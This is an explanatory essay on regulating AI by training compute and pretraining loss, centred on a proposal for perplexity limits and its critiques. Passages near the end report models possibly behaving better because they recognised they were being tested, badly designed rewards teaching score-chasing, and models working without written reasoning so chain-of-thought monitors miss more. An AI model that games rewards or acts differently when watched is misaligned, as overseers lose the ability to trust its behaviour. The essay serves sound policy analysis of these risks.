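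Lawmakers could lower the lines each year as algorithms improve. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, a line at 10^26 would have to fall to about 10^25 in two years and 10^24 in four. The rules would then cover many more developers, most of them with harmless models. Lawmakers could instead raise the lines to keep the number of regulated companies small. The rules would then cover the newest models but leave out last year's, which may be just as dangerous as before and would be cheaper to reproduce. The EU law lets the Commission adjust its threshold and add other benchmarks, so the Commission could combine compute with measures of ability.

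### Whether any amount of compute is safe

Nobody has established an amount of training compute below which every model is safe. Some models clearly are safe, and Anthropic's 2023 policy gives the examples of a language model from 2018 and a system that only plays chess. But people know this from what those models can do rather than from their training compute. The same amount of compute produces a much stronger model today. If the threefold yearly improvement had held since 2018, a developer in 2026 would need one operation for what took about 6,600 in 2018. That trend probably does not hold for very small models, so the figure only roughly indicates how quickly an old limit becomes obsolete.

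A safe amount of compute would also depend on the training data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold reflected the worry that a specialised model could help design a dangerous organism with a thousandth of the compute of a large chatbot, though nobody had shown that 10^23 was safe either.

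A developer can make a narrower claim about a model that closely resembles one already in wide use. If the new model has the same design and training data, with less training compute and no new post-training, it is unlikely to have abilities that the earlier model lacked. The evidence for its safety then comes from tests and use of the earlier model, and the claim holds only until someone finds a better way to use either model. Setting the limit by training loss instead of FLOP would automatically account for better pretraining methods, but not for anything the model gains after pretraining.

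## Predicting which abilities appear at which scale: OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree to limits on training loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Developers can measure loss throughout pretraining, so a limit would give them a point at which to stop before anyone uses the model. Whether such limits would keep models below a dangerous level depends on how closely loss tracks ability, which researchers have disputed since 2022.

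### Measuring how well a model predicts text

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 80% and 20%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, so L is 0.84. Perplexity itself is e^L, here about 2.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

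The text has to be new to the model, or the model could score well by memorizing it. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times. Small differences in the score matter, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the geometric mean probability given to the correct token has risen from 37% to 47%.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. Researchers describe the pattern with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. A common form is

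L = E + kC^(−a)

where C is the training compute and k and a are constants. E is the floor, the part of the loss that comes from the text itself, since no model can always guess what name a programmer will choose for a variable. If a is 0.1, using ten times as much compute shrinks the gap between L and E by about 21%. A developer can fit the curve to small, cheap models and forecast a large model's loss before training it.

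Success on a particular task is harder to forecast because average loss can hide a large change in a rare skill. Suppose one in every 100,000 tokens of the test text requires knowledge of a dangerous technique, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1 as it learns the technique. The average falls by only about 0.00005, too little to notice.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Anyone who hoped to stop just before danger appeared might therefore see no sign in the last harmless model of what the next one could do.

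In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the sudden jumps might be an artefact of how researchers scored the tests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, scores that count only exactly correct answers can jump, while the probability the same models give to each correct token rises smoothly.

For example, if a model must get all 30 steps of a task right and its errors are independent, its chance of finishing is its accuracy on a single step raised to the 30th power.

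| Accuracy at each step | Loss per step | Chance of completing all 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 21% |
| 98% | 0.020 | 55% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 74% |

If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will still fail the task about 65% of the time, assuming errors are independent. Testers who record only finished tasks will therefore see few successes until per-step accuracy approaches 90%, while testers who score each step will see steady improvement from the start.

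This makes forecasting more promising, but danger can still rise abruptly. An attacker gains little from a break-in that stops at step 29 of 30, so the all-or-nothing score is often the right measure of harm. To forecast that score, a developer would have to precisely measure accuracy on the steps of the dangerous task itself. If it expected 97% accuracy per step from its next model and got 99%, the chance of completing the task would be 74% instead of 40%. Post-training can also change the result without changing the pretraining loss. A model that is 90% accurate at each step but learns to notice and repair half of its mistakes will finish 21% of the time instead of 4%.

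Some abilities may appear abruptly however researchers score them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an information-retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. The result refutes the claim that every jump is an artifact of scoring, but it concerns an artificial task and does not show that any dangerous ability has such a minimum. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under a pass-or-fail score and gradual under a finer one. For a developer trying to anticipate danger, taking the finer measurement in time matters more than whether the ability is called emergent.

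### How earlier forecasts turned out

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict the abilities of AI agents a year ahead. They compared six methods by checking how well each would have predicted the known results of 38 models. For their forecasts, they used a method that estimates a future model's Elo rating from its release date, then estimates its benchmark scores from that rating. A model's Elo rating reflects how often people prefer its answers to those of other models.

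Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and that general-purpose agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was close but slightly high. They had worried that their forecasts would be too low, because their method did not account for gains from longer reasoning. The two forecasts differ by 33 points, which shows how much a prediction depends on the effort put into elicitation.

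Forecasts of METR's time horizon were too low. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, while *metr time horizons now 10x year* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 15 minutes in August 2025, so the horizon would reach 4.5 hours by March 2026 at the first rate and 9 hours at the second. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested that month, was at least 16 hours. METR had changed its task suite, but even the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, was nearly double the slower forecast. AISI's forecast for hacking was also too low for the models that came next.

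Real work may show the opposite pattern. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimated the length of research tasks AI can complete in practice. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's models completed inside the company at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Both findings can be true, because benchmarks mostly contain tidy tasks that a computer can grade. Forecasts of dangerous abilities could therefore underestimate AI's ability to write exploits, which a computer can check, and overestimate its ability to run a long operation against people who respond.

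### Pachocki's levels and the limits he proposes

Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, proposes a single measure, loss, instead of a forecast for each task. He argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities, many of them hard to predict, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring them out. On this view, loss measures the underlying abilities available to those later stages. He matches levels of loss on OpenAI's code to abilities the company saw in its models.

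| Log-perplexity | What appeared at about this level |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | Further major abilities, which Pachocki cannot name |

Pachocki writes of the abilities he expects at the last level that "we may not be testing for them today". The best reason to want a measure such as loss is that a capability evaluation covers only abilities that somebody has thought to test. A limit on loss would also hold back unknown abilities, if they depend on loss. Pachocki also expects loss to stay informative after models saturate today's benchmarks.

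His urgency comes partly from OpenAI's results in mathematics. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and they began to solve one after another once it moved to a model at about 0.76. He thinks pretraining research could change just as suddenly, perhaps as soon as 2027. AI systems would then find ways to train better AI systems too quickly for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

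Pachocki therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would agree in advance on a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching the milestone, they could set a higher capability limit with a new condition. Pachocki also wants them to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to look for flaws in the safety cases, before anyone uses such models. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit and no date.

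Loss is a suitable measure for this milestone. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply, OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. Monitors that read the reasoning would then miss more of what models do, so a limit on how far loss may fall could keep those monitors effective even if nobody knew which other abilities would appear.

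### How fast loss is falling

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had a loss of 0.761. OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 in about five months at the faster rate and in almost three years at the slower one. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732, nearly halfway from Astra's loss to 0.70.

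The faster rate may not last. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing power and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, some of the fall in perplexity made up for earlier delays, and a forecast based on the faster rate would predict the next level too early.

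Thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. Anthropic's figures, published in December, are a partial check because they come from a different company and different data. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. A flaw in OpenAI's data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, though it could have exaggerated it.

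### Similar loss, very different abilities

A limit on loss would rule out a dangerous ability only if models above some level of loss always lacked it. OpenAI's chart is evidence against this. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 lie close together on the chart, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

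The following figures, from 机器之心, set OpenAI's loss beside the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index.

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002 and the ability score rose by 22 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, about 70 times as much, and the score rose by 27 points. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

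Loss and capabilities also did not speed up at the same time. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. When loss did start falling much faster in 2026, the index showed no comparable acceleration, according to METR's analysis as reported by 机器之心.

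Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not account for advances outside pretraining, and names reasoning as the main example. Even if the base models already had the abilities and reinforcement learning only brought them out, as he could argue, nobody in 2023 could have known from GPT-4's score of 0.91 that a base model at about that level would later support something like GPT-5.2. To infer safety from loss, a developer would have to know the most that any later training could get out of the base model. The same elicitation problem makes ordinary capability tests unreliable.

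Loss is more useful for comparing base models that will receive the same post-training. If a new base model has a much lower loss than the last one, the developer has good reason to expect a stronger model and to prepare for it. Jared Kaplan (2026) accepts this use in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. He is Anthropic's chief science officer and helped establish scaling laws for language models in 2020.

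### Levels chosen after the event

Pachocki matched abilities to levels of loss after OpenAI had seen both. He acknowledges that it was not clear beforehand that the abilities would appear at those levels. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, made the stronger claim that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels.

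The matches are therefore weak evidence that reaching a given level causes a given ability. OpenAI's models improved in many ways between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the same abilities could be matched to release dates, research budgets or chip purchases. The model at 0.76 may have solved mathematical problems because of its low loss, its reinforcement learning, the time it had to think, or all three together.

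The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is the first that Pachocki has published in advance, but it is too vague to test well, because some striking new ability will probably appear in 2027 whatever happens to loss. For a useful test, OpenAI would have to write down, before it trains the next base model, which tasks the model will be able to do without written reasoning and which monitors will stop working. If several such forecasts came true, there would be much better grounds for setting a limit at a particular level.

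Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Google DeepMind researchers similarly say, according to PYMNTS, that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. A developer who learns that a model can write exploits for well-protected browsers can decide which safeguards to add, but a score of 0.74 gives no basis for choosing one.

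### Comparing scores between companies

A common limit requires scores that are comparable across companies, and today they are not. Claude 1, the first model Anthropic lists, had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, while GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. Claude 1 is obviously not the better model, despite its lower loss. The two companies use different test data, and some texts are much easier to predict than others.

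The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, also affects the score. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 273 each. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and the other's cuts it into 250, their log-perplexities are 0.91 and 1.09. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, 0.273 per byte, or 0.39 when converted to bits.

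This could affect OpenAI's chart, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the change. If they don't, and the new tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens, the chart understates pretraining progress after GPT-4 and makes GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 look more alike than they are. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 would be much less affected, since both came after the change.

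Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, supported OpenAI's disclosure and reported a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base. He said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is fair because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data, but Suleyman called this access a special case. He suggested that companies report bits per byte and find other test data to share. Whoever held a common test set would have to keep it secret, because a company that trained on it would get a falsely low score.

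Even if the comparison were fair, the floor would still be unknown, which Pachocki lists as one of the difficulties. With a = 0.1 in the scaling law above, a developer going from 0.76 to 0.70 would need about 4 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.30, but about 110 times as much if it is 0.60. Without knowing the floor, nobody can tell whether that step of 0.06 is a modest improvement or an enormous one. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will mean larger leaps in intelligence, so equal steps between limits would allow larger and larger leaps.

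### Getting round a limit

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this version would be good on balance but worse than other ways of slowing down.

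They worry that companies could game the score. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is negative infinity. An auditor would spot that trick, but there are subtler ones. If a model's loss on one token in 200 rose by 10, its average loss would rise by 0.05, equal to about four months of OpenAI's recent progress. Larsen and colleagues also point out that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for example when a company has a genuine reason to train for something other than predicting the next token.

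Kaplan shares this concern. According to 机器之心, he argues that customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company could let the loss rise at almost no cost, for instance by changing how it ends the training run. Making a finished model look weaker on a broad set of benchmarks is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

Another problem is that better training methods would accumulate while companies waited. If algorithms became three times as efficient during a year's pause, the first training run afterwards would have the equivalent of three times the compute, even on the same chips. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well as the training runs. They add that almost any way of slowing AI creates some such backlog, but the time gained can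 still be worth it.

Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build stronger systems despite the perplexity limit. They see this as a reason to add restrictions, not to reject the limit.

Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining alone could make models more dangerous, because companies would put more reinforcement learning into smaller base models. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, so a few faulty ones are hard to avoid. As evidence, Kaplan cites four models that went through post-training at the same time. Their scores on an automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest and weakest base model to 3.10, 2.79 and then 2.67 for the largest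 and strongest.

Four models from one company are little evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. The model with the best score, Claude Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it knew it was being observed. Lower loss could have made it better at recognising tests, and that ability is one of the dangers Pachocki wants the limit to guard against.

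### Adoption so far

METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Microsoft promised to keep sharing its progress in pretraining, and Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December, but neither company committed to a limit on loss.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measurements made after post-training. These would include a combined benchmark score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to employees' would test unreleased models, and a company would wait some days before using a new internal model to develop its successors.

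This combination would cover the largest gap in Pachocki's measure, but it would again rely on tests of particular abilities, which can miss abilities nobody has looked for. Still, loss has a clear advantage over raw computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, the threshold in the California and New York laws. Several of them were among the most capable models in the world, and their falling loss would at least have shown that pretraining was improving.
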